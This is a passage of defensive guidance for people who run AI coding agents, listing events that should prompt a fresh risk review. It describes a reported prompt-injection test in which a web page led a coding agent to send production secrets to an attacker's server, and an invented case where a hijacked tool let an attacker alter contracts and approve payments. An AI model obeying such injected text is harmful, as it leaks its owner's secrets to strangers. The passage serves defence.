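A decision is only as good as the facts behind it, and four kinds of event should reopen it.

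A new secret on the machine is the easiest change to overlook. If the hobbyist logs in to an employer's network from the laptop, the worst possible loss rises above $2,000. The six agencies give an invented example in which an organisation checks a purchasing agent's permissions only when it first deploys the agent. An attacker later takes over a minor tool the agent uses and can then change contracts and approve payments.

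A new source of untrusted text increases the risk even if the agent has access to the same secrets as before. Connecting the agent to a public issue tracker, installing a skill and turning on web access all let more strangers get text to it.

A new model can be more or less resistant to attack than the last one. Heaton (2026), in *Your AI coding agent can read everything you can*, describes a test by the security company Adversa AI in which a web page made GitHub's Copilot CLI agent send a file of production secrets to the attacker's server in 28 seconds. One model carried out the attack in half the attempts, while two others refused. With automatic model selection, the user neither chooses the model nor sees which one is running. GitHub declined to treat the problem as a vulnerability. An owner who relies on one model's test results should therefore select that model by name and check the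 results again before switching.

When someone discloses a flaw in the sandbox, the owner should stop unattended sessions until the fix is in place. If the flaw could have exposed a key, as in Docker Sandboxes, the owner should also replace the key. Anyone who depends on a sandbox should subscribe to its maker's security notices to learn of such flaws.
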